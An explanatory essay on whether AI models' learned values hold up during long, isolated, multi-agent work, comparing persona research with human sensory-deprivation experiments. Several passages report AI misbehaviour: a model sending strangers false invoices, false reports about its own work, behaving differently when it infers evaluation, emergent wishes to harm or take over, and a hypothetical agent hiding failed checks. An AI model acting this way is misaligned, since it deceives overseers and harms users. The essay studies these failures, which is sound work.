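# Do human-derived values survive radical changes of environment?

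## What the question asks and what is needed to judge it

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained further to act as helpful assistants. They learn much of their behavior from human writing, from people's ratings of their answers, and from documents in which people describe the character they want a model to have. A model's human-derived values are the lasting priorities it picks up in these ways.

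For the first few years, models mostly acted on those values in short conversations, with a person reading every reply. Companies now also leave them to work on their own. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run at the AI company Anthropic in which 1,000 agents, all running one model, spent 28.7 hours writing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent led the other 999, and no researcher steered them. The same job had earlier taken dozens of agents 11 days, with a researcher directing them.

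Whoever decides whether to allow such work will usually have a good record of ordinary conversation to go on, in which the model tells the truth, admits mistakes and declines to help with crimes. They must judge how well that record predicts the model's behavior when it works for weeks with nobody to talk to, or in a thousand copies at once. Running more copies raises the chance of a failure even if each copy is as reliable as a single one. If a model lapses seriously in one run out of a thousand, a single run will almost certainly go well, but the chance of at least one serious lapse in 1,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

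No human has lived in such a setting, though some have experienced partly similar conditions. Psychologists have studied people in isolation, confinement and sensory deprivation, an experimental condition that greatly reduces what a person sees, hears and feels, or makes it monotonous. If models inherit human weaknesses along with human values, these findings suggest what to look for in a model.

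### How a model comes to have values

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict how books, news articles, code and arguments on web forums continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting human text well requires some model of human beings. They gave a pretrained model the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. The model continued with David weighing friendship against ambition and writing a lukewarm reference. To write that continuation, it had to represent both motives and the conflict between them. A model at this stage can write honest characters and liars equally well, and has no settled character of its own.

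In post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) to make the replies they prefer more likely. This produces the assistant character, the helpful persona that the model shows by default. Anthropic described an early version of this in 2024, when it trained chosen traits into Claude, including a readiness to look at things from several perspectives.

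In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, sorts the current methods into two classes. The first rewards good conduct while the model practises tasks by trial and error; a grader, usually another AI, scores each action against a written "spec" or "constitution". Pachocki calls this effective in the average case but brittle in situations that training didn't cover. The second builds on pretraining, by adding texts that show good conduct or by steering the model towards the better characters it has already learned. Its weakness is that enough further training on very hard objectives can teach a model to bend its good-sounding reasoning towards whatever achieves the goal.

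Values derived from humans can be bad. Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training* that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings, made the model extremely sycophantic because users had rewarded flattery. So the survival of a model's values is good only if those values were good in the first place.

It is also unclear what holds the values. Marks and colleagues think it fraught to attribute values to the underlying network, but sensible to attribute them to the characters it produces, as one does with characters in a novel. They are unsure how complete this picture is. If it is roughly right, a model's good conduct can fail either because the assistant's priorities change or because the model shifts to producing some other character. Researchers call a gradual departure from an earlier pattern "persona drift" when it concerns the character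 and "goal drift" when it concerns an assigned goal.

An agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. Each agent in Martin's account had a command line, a file editor, a sealed-off computer without internet access and a database shared with the other agents. Work is long-horizon when an agent pursues a task for hours, days or longer with little human input. At each step, the model produces its next output from its context, which is the text available to it, including the record of its earlier actions. Its parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so any change in its behavior between the first day and the twentieth must come from what is in its context and the situations it meets.

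Contexts have a limited length, and a long job exceeds it. Then either the software compresses the record or another agent takes over. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports that one developer lets long-running agents retire. A new agent starts up, and the old one passes on what it knows and then signs off, sometimes with "nice working with you". The two agents are copies, meaning separate running instances of one trained model. They have the same parameters and differ only in their contexts.

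### Values, attitudes and norms

AI research often uses the word "value" loosely. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. They use "preferences" instead, which can reduce a value to a choice between two answers. Social psychology offers a more exact definition.

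A value is a lasting priority that guides choices across many situations. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives the example of honesty, which may matter at work, in sport, in politics, among friends and among strangers. Values are broader than attitudes and norms, which usually concern particular acts, objects or situations. Each person also ranks values by importance, and this ranking characterises the person. Nearly everyone favours both honesty and success, but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict.

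An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing. Albarracin (2021) takes this definition from Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, whose wording is probably the most conventional in the field. An agent that rates a software library as unreliable has an attitude, and an afternoon of using the library without problems might reverse it without changing any of the agent's values.

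A norm is a shared rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow. In one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, a norm holds only when people prefer to conform if others do, and believe that others will. Without those others, the second condition fails, even if nobody's values have changed. For example, "Claim a task before you start it" makes sense in a team of 1,000 agents but is pointless for an agent working alone.

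Because values are so general, the same value can require quite different acts in a new setting. Suppose an agent spends three weeks moving a company's customer records to a new system and writes a report each evening. In conversation, honesty had mostly meant answering questions truthfully. Now nobody asks, so honesty means volunteering that a check failed on one batch, marking a guessed birth date as a guess, or correcting an earlier report. Some familiar habits, such as the apologies and polite caveats that a human reader might have wanted, no longer serve a purpose. An observer who counted caveats would see a steep fall and might wrongly conclude that the agent had become less honest. An observer could just as easily make the opposite mistake and judge the agent honest because its reports keep their careful tone, even if they leave out the failed batch.

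Schwartz's account explains why conduct is an uncertain guide to values. How far a value contributes to an act depends on its importance to the person and its relevance to the situation, and most acts involve several values at once. A new setting can therefore change which values affect conduct without changing their order of importance. Surveys have a similar problem. One widely used set of questions sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists". Schwartz cites a study that replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs". More people counted as materialists under the new item when unemployment was high, and under the old item when inflation was high, so what looked like a deep orientation partly reflected the state of the economy.

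Changed behaviour alone does not prove that values have changed, but not every change in behaviour can be explained away like this. If the records agent hides the failed batch because it now puts finishing on time above telling the truth, its priorities have changed in practice, whatever the cause.

### Three grades of survival

"Do the values survive?" can mean at least three things, and the records agent can illustrate them all.

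At the lowest grade of survival, the model still professes the value. Halfway through the second week, someone asks the agent whether a progress report should mention failed checks, and it says yes. This is worth knowing, since a model that no longer endorsed honesty would have a serious problem. But the agent gives up nothing by saying yes, and its training contained many examples of that answer.

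A higher grade is that the model still acts on the value when doing so has a disadvantage. The evening report does mention the failed batch, although the admission means two more days of work. There is some real evidence at this grade. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a twelve-week project in which AI agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all, without being required to. That is encouraging, though we don't know how many of the other 42 had errors to correct. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a much worse case. Seven models were each given $300, a computer, 72 hours and the instruction to make as much money as possible. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it had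 not done. This is stronger evidence than any statement the model could make in favour of honesty. But it was a single run under an instruction that pushed hard towards money, and it doesn't show whether the length of the run mattered, since the same model might have sent the invoices in its first ten minutes.

At the last grade, the model returns to the value once normal conditions are restored. Suppose the records agent did begin to hide failures in the second week. At the end of the third, a person comes back, chats with it, gives it small tasks and asks how the job went. If the agent now admits the false reports, the setting had suppressed its honesty without replacing it. If it defends them, or starts to be slightly dishonest in the small tasks too, some of the change has carried over to normal conditions.

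An operator can always return a model to normal conditions by deleting the context and starting a fresh copy, which will behave as the model did before the job because the parameters never changed. That kind of return is nearly automatic and shows little about whether values survive, and a person who comes out of isolation has no equivalent. A return is more informative when the context stays, or notes from the job pass to the next agent, and only the tasks and the people or agents around the model go back to normal.

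Which grade matters depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know whether the trained model is sound will care a good deal about whether the agent returns to honesty. But someone who must rely on three weeks of its reports needs it to have been honest throughout, because a later return to honesty does not by itself correct those reports.

### How an agent's setting differs from human life

Machine learning researchers call this difficulty distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it now meets. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) compare it to flying a plane for the first time or travelling in a country with a very different culture. Their main example is a cleaning robot trained on factory floors. In an office, it may use chemicals that are far too harsh, or meet a pet for the first time and try to wash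 it with soap. The robot harms the pet because it misreads the situation, not out of ill will, and Amodei and colleagues see its confidence in that misreading as a large part of the danger. They want a system in new conditions to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly.

Their mathematics also shows why a long record of good conversations is limited evidence of performance in a new job. Suppose a situation x came up in the conversations with frequency p₀(x) and will come up in the new job with frequency p\*(x). If the right response to each situation stays the same, one can estimate performance in the new job by giving each observed case the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x). A situation that made up 1% of the conversations and will make up 10% of the job counts ten times. If it had come up only once in a million conversations, its weight would be 100,000, and the estimate would depend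 on a handful of cases. If it had never come up, there would be no estimate at all, and more conversations of the same kind would barely help with either problem.

This is the pessimistic reading, because it assumes the model won't generalise, which values are supposed to do. But generalisation can be patchy. Pachocki mentions an incident involving the company Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that clearly went against the spirit of what they had learned. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model used by the company's own staff failed in ways that its existing tests had not captured.

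An agent's setting departs from human life in at least six respects:

- It has no body. Human writing takes one for granted, and models sometimes carry on as if they had one too. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending business and told a customer it would deliver "in person", in a navy blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes described running code on a laptop of its own. That is a false report about its own work, and it looks more like a borrowed human habit than a plan to deceive.
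- It has no rest. An agent can pause, and one of the models in the Bottleneck Labs experiment did so for over 40 hours, but it resumes with the same context it had before. During the Fermat run the software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going.
- It has little company. Days may pass without a word from a person, and any colleagues are likely to be other agents.
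- It reads vast amounts of its own output. The Fermat team produced about a third of the earlier project's six billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which comes to some two million per agent. Each agent's earlier text feeds into its later text, so a small oddity can grow. Some runs may end in an attractor state, a pattern of behaviour that they tend to settle into whatever their starting point.
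- Its copies are interchangeable. A person who files a false report has to live with the consequences and a damaged reputation. The copy that filed it may have retired before anyone notices, and its successor has the same parameters and, quite possibly, the same weakness.
- It often cannot tell whether events are real. Developers test models in simulated offices and with invented emergencies, so an agent may have grounds to suspect that a real one is staged. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of label to its code only when under evaluation. The model then did add the labels when it was told, or could infer, that an evaluation was under way. Psychologists know the human version as an expectation effect, a change that comes from what the subject thinks the experiment is about. Pachocki's demand is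 that future models hold human values whether or not they believe a human is supervising them.

Some of these conditions have a rough counterpart in a polar hut or an isolation chamber, but others, especially the interchangeable copies, have none. A single job can also combine all six, so if an agent's conduct changes, we can't tell from that job alone which condition caused it.

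## Deciding how far evidence about people applies to models

People and models can react to similar settings for different reasons. Findings about isolated people help predict a model's behavior only if there is some reason why isolation would affect the model in the same way.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that human values may break down under distribution shift, as machine learning systems can, and saw no reason to think people are exempt. Even helpful AIs could give people new powers, or change their circumstances, faster than they can mature morally. Their values would then no longer apply, or would lead to more or less random judgments. In one of Dai's examples, a computer game accidentally evolves creatures who seem to be sentient, and the player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down. People's gut feelings developed without experience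 of such cases. Leaving the game running isn't automatically the safe choice, since it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

The meaning of "breaking down" isn't obvious here. If people's values define what is good from their own point of view, there seems to be no other standard the values could fail to meet. Dai answered that it would be odd to treat near-random reactions as someone's real values. A more practical test is whether people's priorities still guide their choices consistently, and whether people stand by those choices once life is normal again. Other researchers objected that people can reason explicitly, notice that a situation is strange and slow down. Dai agreed that reason and gut feeling can check each other, but thought both can go wrong in the same direction, as they perhaps do in cults.

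Dai was writing about people, and by analogy, so applying the argument to models takes a further step. If people behave sensibly only within a limited range of situations, most of what they have written comes from inside that range, and a model that learned its values from this text has few good examples of what to do outside it. Some prisoners, castaways and absolute rulers did write from the edge of that range, and their accounts may teach a model how people lose their values as well as how they keep them.

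### Three routes

A model could come to behave like an isolated person by imitation. Its training data includes many stories about isolation, and when its context starts to resemble one, it continues accordingly. Suppose the records agent notes on day nine that nobody has replied since Monday. In a likely continuation, the narrator becomes suspicious or careless. If transfer works this way, the model's behaviour will depend more on the story than on the model's actual situation. The behaviour should change when the context describes isolation, even if help is one message away, and in the way writers describe. If novelists exaggerate how fast solitude drives people mad, the model will also deteriorate faster than isolated people do.

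Evidence about people can also apply to models because the two share a structure, regardless of any stories the model has learned from. Any learner that relies on outside feedback to keep to its norms will lose them when the feedback stops, whether it is a person or a program trained on no text. To see how this could happen, suppose each step of a job adds one unit of error to an agent's conduct, and the agent carries all its earlier error forward because it takes its own past behaviour as an example. After 100 steps, the error is 100 units. If a supervisor removes a fifth of the accumulated error at every step, the error x settles where x = 0.8(x + 1), which is only 4 units. The agent is equally error-prone in both cases, and its supervised record would give little warning of how it behaves without the supervisor. If shared structure is what matters, the change in conduct should grow with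 the number of uncorrected steps and shrink once corrections resume, whether or not anything in the context mentions solitude.

The evidence about people may also not apply to models at all. Isolation may affect people only because they have bodies, lose sleep, or feel fear and loneliness, and a model need not have any of these traits. If so, isolation itself would not affect the model. The model could still fail in the same setting for other reasons, but the evidence about people would be a poor guide to when or how.

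Different effects seen in people may well carry over to models through different mechanisms, and some may not carry over at all. A model could imitate the suspicion of a lonely narrator, lose its reporting habits because no one corrects it, and show nothing that corresponds to exhaustion.

### The case for imitation

Imitation gets most of its support from the persona selection model, the theory that an assistant behaves like a character whom the network learned to write in pretraining and post-training then refined. As Marks and colleagues state it, pretraining leaves the network with many possible assistant characters, each with some probability. Every training example, made up of an input x and a reply y, then shifts the probabilities towards the characters who would have given that reply:

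P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

Suppose there are only two candidates, an honest helper and a saboteur, with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the helper. Suppose also that the saboteur is 50 times as likely to answer an ordinary request with code that contains a security hole. One such reply in the training data cuts the odds to about 2 to 1, and a second makes the saboteur more likely, by about 25 to 1. Real training moves in much smaller steps, but researchers have seen the pattern. Models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This wider change didn't occur when the training requests openly asked for insecure code, which makes sense if writing it on request is no sign of malice. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century,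 and said there were 38 US states.

The context also shifts the probabilities, without changing the parameters. If a user fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the model tends to comply with the next one. A three-week job fills the context with the agent's own behavior, so an early lapse could serve as evidence that the agent is prone to lapses.

Some human-like behaviour under strain also fits the theory. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues doubt that training rewarded such reactions. They think the network was probably predicting how a human would react in the assistant's place.

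There is also evidence from inside the networks. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controls the misbehaviour learned from bad examples also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a simple classifier can detect emotion from the internal activity of both purely pretrained models and finished assistants, so post-training did not create the representation. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence is biased if researchers find features carried over from pretraining easier to interpret than features learned later, which may be the case.

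*Story Imprinting* (2026), the most direct test of imitation, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters, with no AI in them. In 100 of the stories, someone insults a helpful person, who from then on gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The trained model then advised users on everyday problems that were not in the stories. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

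In a second experiment, the characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested they disliked the work. After training on these stories, a model called Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories. The characters never said they disliked the work, so the model could not have learned the preference by copying their words.

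The models copied some characters more than others. When helpful and dismissive characters had different quirks, Kimi-K2.6 adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. If stories of isolation work the same way, an assistant would take after a conscientious scientist in a polar hut more than an embittered prisoner. That would be good news, but it is a guess, because the stories used in training were about people talking to each other. The models had also just trained on thousands of stories of one type, while accounts of isolation are sparse in pretraining text.

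*Story Imprinting* notes that its results may conflict with the persona selection model, presumably because a story about a human colleague is not direct evidence about an AI assistant. In both accounts, though, human characters shape the assistant, and imitation requires nothing more. Other work disagrees about how unified the resulting character is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that post-training may assemble the assistant from fragments of many speakers, along with their values. The assistant might then value things nobody intended, and an unusual setting could bring out a fragment that ordinary conversation never does. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) is more reassuring, and describes the assistant as having a special place among a model's characters. A model that expects the assistant at first assigns unusually low probabilities to text written in another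 role, and these recover only as evidence for the other role builds up. Weeks of gloomy notes about being alone could therefore have more effect than a single note, which might do little.

### Where the persona account may run out

Marks and colleagues don't know whether understanding the assistant character is enough to predict the whole system. At one extreme, the network might have alien goals and merely play the assistant. At the other, it might have no goals and run the character much as an operating system runs a program. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's text, the coin landed on the side for the dice problem 88% of the time and on the side for the poisoning plan 1% of the time. Across many variants of the message, the purely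 pretrained version mostly stayed near 50%. So the assistant's preferences can affect text that isn't in the assistant's voice, which wouldn't happen if the network were a neutral simulator. One of several possible explanations is that the character's traits leak slightly into everything the network writes.

Two of the theory's stated limits matter a good deal for long autonomous work. The theory may apply less well as developers do more reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. Marks and colleagues say the size of that effect is an open question, but they had not noticed any weakening during 2025, when such training grew substantially. The theory may also apply less well in settings far from human experience, such as running hundreds of scattered factories. Fiction has few characters who coordinate with many copies of themselves or live comfortably without lasting memory, so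 a model in that position has little to imitate, good or bad.

The character can also break down altogether. When researchers asked an assistant to repeat one word many times, its output sometimes degenerated into text resembling its training data. Studies of people would not have predicted this, because a bored person might refuse or make mistakes but would not start reciting old web pages.

### Evidence on the other two routes

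There is little direct evidence that people and models share structure. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or put them into comparable states. One is their own experiment on sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and earned the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. In every pair, that copy later learned a new task faster. The other copy's slower learning resembles the helplessness of animals that could not escape electric shocks, which suggests that feedback unconnected to action can harm a learner even if it has no body. But the experiment changed the copies' parameters, which stay fixed in a working agent, and it measured speed of learning, not adherence to a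 norm.

The case against applying evidence about people to models looks strong wherever a human effect clearly depends on the body. But models can have internal states that work somewhat like bodily ones, so their lack of a body doesn't settle the question. Earlier researchers had found a "pain direction" in several models, a pattern of internal activity that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear or sadness. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, amplified this pattern in the model Qwen2.5-32B and let it choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when Ferrara amplified sadness instead. Yet when Ferrara asked the model in other trials what had changed, it never named pain in 2,880 attempts.

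A model can thus be in a state that alters its choices without reporting it, so asking an isolated agent how it is doing would be a weak test of its state. But Ferrara induced that state artificially, so the experiment gives no reason to think that isolation would produce it. "Pain" may also be too strong a word, because in a separate test the amplified pattern made models write that they felt guilty or worthless, but never that anything hurt.

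### An observation that would tell the routes apart

A human-like response alone can't show how a model produced it. In 2025, researchers gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire, and its score rose after it read stories of traumatic events and fell again after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber showed the same texts to models from three other developers and asked what a person would score after reading them. All three correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 may have been in something like an anxious state or may have given the answers that usually follow such a story, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. None of the audited studies that used models trained on text had ruled out the second explanation with a test.

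An experiment on people shows that how they learn a fear can matter even when the response looks the same. Some participants received a shock after seeing a certain face, some watched another person receive it, and some were only told that it would come. All three groups later reacted to the face with the same fear. When the experimenters showed the face too briefly to be seen consciously, the first two groups still reacted, but those who had only been told about the shock did not.

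An informative test of isolation would separate the effect of being told one is alone from the effect of actually losing feedback. Suppose many copies of the records agent do the same job, and half of them are told in their instructions that nobody will contact them for three weeks. Within each half, an automatic checker sends routine corrections to some copies and none to the others. The test measures how often the copies admit a failed batch in the evening report when admitting it means more work.

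If the effect comes from imitation, the note will make copies less honest even when they still receive corrections. If it comes from shared structure, uncorrected copies will become less honest the longer they run, with or without the note. If the human effects don't transfer to models, neither the note nor the lack of corrections should affect honesty.

A model that receives no corrections may infer that it is alone, even without a note, and start to imitate a lonely person. To control for a similar problem, Schulz and Scheuber propose running the same procedure on a learner that has never trained on language. Such a learner can't be imitating a castaway, so if its trained habits also decay when feedback stops, shared structure is a better explanation than imitation. But because this learner can't be honest or dishonest, it could only support the general mechanism. Evidence about honesty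 would have to come from the agent itself.

### Can a model learn kindness from text?

The dispute over routes reflects a deeper disagreement about where human values come from. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, think that kindness is an accident of human biology and history. The book's online supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, offers a guess about how it arose. Early humans had to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as templates and imagine being the other person. Imagining another person's feelings also stirred their own, which is why people wince when a rock lands on somebody else's toe. A model doesn't start with anything like a human brain and has to learn about people from the outside, so it could predict the wince without having any similar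 reaction.

Yudkowsky and Soares think human values also depend on accidents of culture. Belief in the equality of souls before God helped end slavery, for example, but a species with different brains would have reacted differently to the same ideas. They conclude that nobody can simply raise an AI like a child and expect it to turn out well.

The same history can support the opposite conclusion. For most of it, people lived alongside slaves without much objection, though their instincts were presumably the same as those of people who now find slavery horrifying. The difference is culture, and much of culture is written down, so a model could learn concern for strangers from text, much as a modern reader does. The main objection is that people take on the habits of those they admire because inborn drives make them want to. A model may lack those drives, so text might teach it what a norm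 requires without making it care.

Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes a middle position. Evolution could not give early humans a direct motive to spread their genes, because they had no concept of doing so, whereas models have concepts such as honesty from early in training. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that these concepts will shape what models do. Carlsmith also thinks that good behaviour has so far generalised fairly well to new situations, and that people who count models' strange failures as evidence should also count their successes. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that models' underlying motives are quite alien. But an image classifier can classify images in an inhuman way and still be reliable enough to use, and the same might be true of an agent that only has to follow instructions safely.

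*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that even if today's assistants were thoroughly human-like, they would not respond to becoming superintelligent as humans would, and so would not end up with the values that humans would reach. A weaker version of this claim applies to a three-week job: two agents that behave alike today can still develop differently under the same strain.

The good conduct of current models in ordinary conversation is fair evidence that text and feedback can pass on the content of human values. It is much weaker evidence that they also pass on whatever keeps those values steady in people. Findings about people are therefore more useful as warnings than as reassurance. If isolated people lose some habit, a model may have learned that pattern from their accounts, so it is worth checking for. But people who keep their values in isolation may do so because they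 fear shame or think about going home, and a model may have neither reason.

### Matching the conditions

Researchers who study mental illness in animals also have to decide whether a laboratory cause is comparable to a human one. The cause should mean the same thing to the subject, even if the two are physically different. Schulz and Scheuber point out that a rat given an inescapable shock and an agent given an uncontrollable failure can both learn that nothing they do will change the outcome. The table pairs human and model conditions by what they mean to the subject.

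| Human condition | Nearest model condition | Main way the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory deprivation | A nearly empty or unchanging context, with no task | A model has no constant stream of sensation to lose, and between outputs nothing happens to it at all |
| Monotonous work | Thousands of almost identical steps | The steps stay in the context as examples to continue, and extreme repetition can break the character |
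| Being alone | Long-horizon work with no messages from people | There is no evidence that a model needs company, though it can imitate people who do |
| Loss of guidance from others | No corrections, reviews or replies | The parameters stay fixed, so the loss can act only through the context |
| Confinement with a small crew | A fixed team of agents with shared files and no outside contact | The colleagues may be copies with the same weaknesses, and an operator can replace any of them |
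| Lack of sleep | A long run that fills the context | A pause restores nothing, and compressing the record causes forgetting, not rest |
| Sudden power | Wide permissions, or command of many other agents | An operator can withdraw the power at once, and the agent may suspect that it isn't real |
| Knowing that one is in an experiment | Signs in the context that the task is a test | The model may have read about the very procedure |
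| Return to normal life | Ordinary tasks and company, with the old context or notes kept | An operator can erase the whole experience with a fresh start, which no person can have |

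## What the sensory deprivation experiments show about attitudes

Sensory deprivation experiments offer unusually clean evidence about how a bare environment affects people's views, because psychologists can randomly assign volunteers to a dark, silent room or to a comparison group that stays outside. They can't do this with shipwreck or prison. But the experimenters mostly measured attitudes, often towards subjects the volunteers had hardly thought about, so conclusions about values need a further argument.

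### The McGill experiments

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Donald Hebb and his students at McGill University in Montreal paid young men to lie on a cot for as long as they were willing. The men wore frosted goggles that let through light but no shapes, and cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips, and they heard only the noise of a fan. The researchers wanted to remove variety more than sensation itself. Doane (1955), in *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, a thesis from the same project, proposed that normal perception depends on input that keeps varying, and that hallucinations may appear when the variation stops. Doane compared the hallucinations with the sensations amputees feel in a missing limb, and with the visions of some cataract patients whose eyes are bandaged.

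The students found confinement surprisingly hard to bear. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, some quit after a day despite the $20 wage, while others lasted six days. One saw a set of gigantic false teeth floating down a river on a raft, and another felt pellets from a small rocket ship hit his arm. The hallucinations stopped as soon as the students left, but for hours afterwards they had headaches and could not study. The McGill group also found that confinement impaired their thinking and perception.

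Later work made these effects look less dramatic. The Human Resources Research Office (HumRRO), which did research for the US Army, ran the largest programme. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) reports that 176 soldiers each spent up to four days alone in a dark, nearly soundproof room, while others lived normally on the base. The isolated men did worse on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones, such as a listening test of alertness. In one test, about three-quarters of the isolated men saw flashes, patterns or scenes in the dark, but so did about three-quarters of the comparison group, who had only just come in from normal life. Without that comparison, researchers would have attributed these sightings to days of deprivation, when a short time in the dark can produce them.

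### Hungry for something to hear

Much of the interest in attitudes came from the fear that captors in prison camps could use isolation to implant beliefs. According to *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*, a 2016 review, funders paid for the research because of this worry about "brainwashing" but did not admit it at first.

W. H. Bexton, one of Hebb's students, ran the first attitude study in 1953. According to Suedfeld's *Conceptual and Environmental Complexity as Factors in Attitude Change* (1963), students heard recorded talks arguing that poltergeists, telekinesis and other psychic phenomena are real, and could ask to hear them again. Nine of the 14 confined students did. Only 2 of the 17 students in the comparison group did, although Bexton paid them extra for each further hearing. If confinement made no difference, a gap at least this large in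 the same direction would occur by chance in about one in 300 such studies. Both groups became more inclined to believe in psychic phenomena, the confined students considerably more so.

Confinement may have made the participants easier to persuade, or they may have been so bored that they would listen to anything and so heard the arguments more often. In another of Bexton's experiments, confined students asked for records that most people outside confinement found unpleasant, which supports the boredom explanation. Repetition could then explain some of the extra persuasion, even if the participants' judgment was not weakened.

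It is also unclear how much of an opinion the students had to begin with, and people are much easier to persuade when they don't already have one. Suedfeld says a pilot study had shown that undergraduates at the university disbelieved in psychic phenomena. But Myers and colleagues note that students in a closely related McGill experiment began with surprisingly neutral views, and quote Bexton's remark that most subjects had read little about the evidence.

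A 1961 experiment by Gibby and Adams, which Suedfeld also reviews, separated the effects of confinement and the message more carefully. Psychiatric patients spent four hours in darkness and silence, then heard a 14-minute tape telling them that they were more likeable and worthwhile than they believed. Their ratings of themselves improved more than those of patients who only heard the tape, patients who only went through the confinement, and patients who did neither. People's opinions of themselves presumably matter more to them than their opinions about poltergeists. But these patients heard a kind message from people who were treating them, and they might not have been as open to an unwelcome one.

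### What happened when people already had opinions

HumRRO repeated the McGill attitude study with soldiers who had already expressed a definite view of Turks, for or against. After 48 hours, 45 isolated men and 64 men from the comparison group could listen to a three-minute message that contradicted their view, as often as they liked for 75 minutes. The isolated men again asked for more repeats than the comparison group, but this time they did not change their minds more.

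In the final figures, both groups' attitudes moved towards the message, although Suedfeld, who had seen only a preliminary analysis, reported no significant shift among the soldiers. Averaged over the subgroups, the shift was about 3.0 points in the isolated men and 4.8 in the comparison group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some of this movement may not have been persuasion, because people with extreme scores on one test tend to score nearer the middle on the next. That would affect both groups alike, so the comparison still counts against the idea that isolation makes people generally easier to persuade.

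The effect of isolation may have depended on intelligence. Among the isolated men, those who scored in the lower half on an intelligence test shifted by about 4.3 points, and those in the upper half by about 1.8. In the comparison group, the two halves shifted by similar amounts, 4.6 and 4.9. Myers and colleagues suspect that the more intelligent isolated men noticed the attempt to influence them and resisted it. The pattern was not statistically significant by the usual standard, so on its own it would be weak support for that explanation.

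In one sensory deprivation experiment, soldiers repeated pairs of words aloud, supposedly to memorise them. For half of them, "Greeks" always came with words such as "kind" and "Armenians" with words such as "cruel"; for the rest, the pairing was reversed. Among men who did not work out the purpose, the isolated ones shifted their ratings of the two peoples by 2.7 points in the intended direction, compared with 0.5 in the comparison group. Among those who did work it out, the isolated men showed a smaller effect than the comparison group. Isolation may therefore make people easier to influence when they don't recognise an attempt to change their minds, and more resistant when they do. But the men weren't randomly assigned to work out the purpose, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

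The extra effect on the isolated men also did not last. When the soldiers rated the two peoples again after leaving isolation, the groups no longer differed significantly. Myers and colleagues could not say why.

### Suedfeld's experiment

Peter Suedfeld, then a doctoral student at Princeton, tried to remove the features that might have hidden an effect in the HumRRO study. He wanted people who had no firm view to defend and no reason to suspect that anyone was trying to persuade them. From 334 Rutgers University students who volunteered, he chose 60 who were neutral about Turks. They had rated Turks from 1 to 7 on three scales (good to bad, pleasant to unpleasant, clean to dirty), so totals could range from 3 to 21, with 12 exactly neutral. He accepted totals from 9 to 15.

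Suedfeld also sorted the students by how they handled conflicting information, based on how they completed unfinished sentences about authority, relationships and uncertainty. "Concrete" thinkers draw few distinctions and tend to settle on one side, while "abstract" thinkers keep several considerations in mind at once. He found too few extremely abstract thinkers to form a group, so the students he called abstract were only moderately so.

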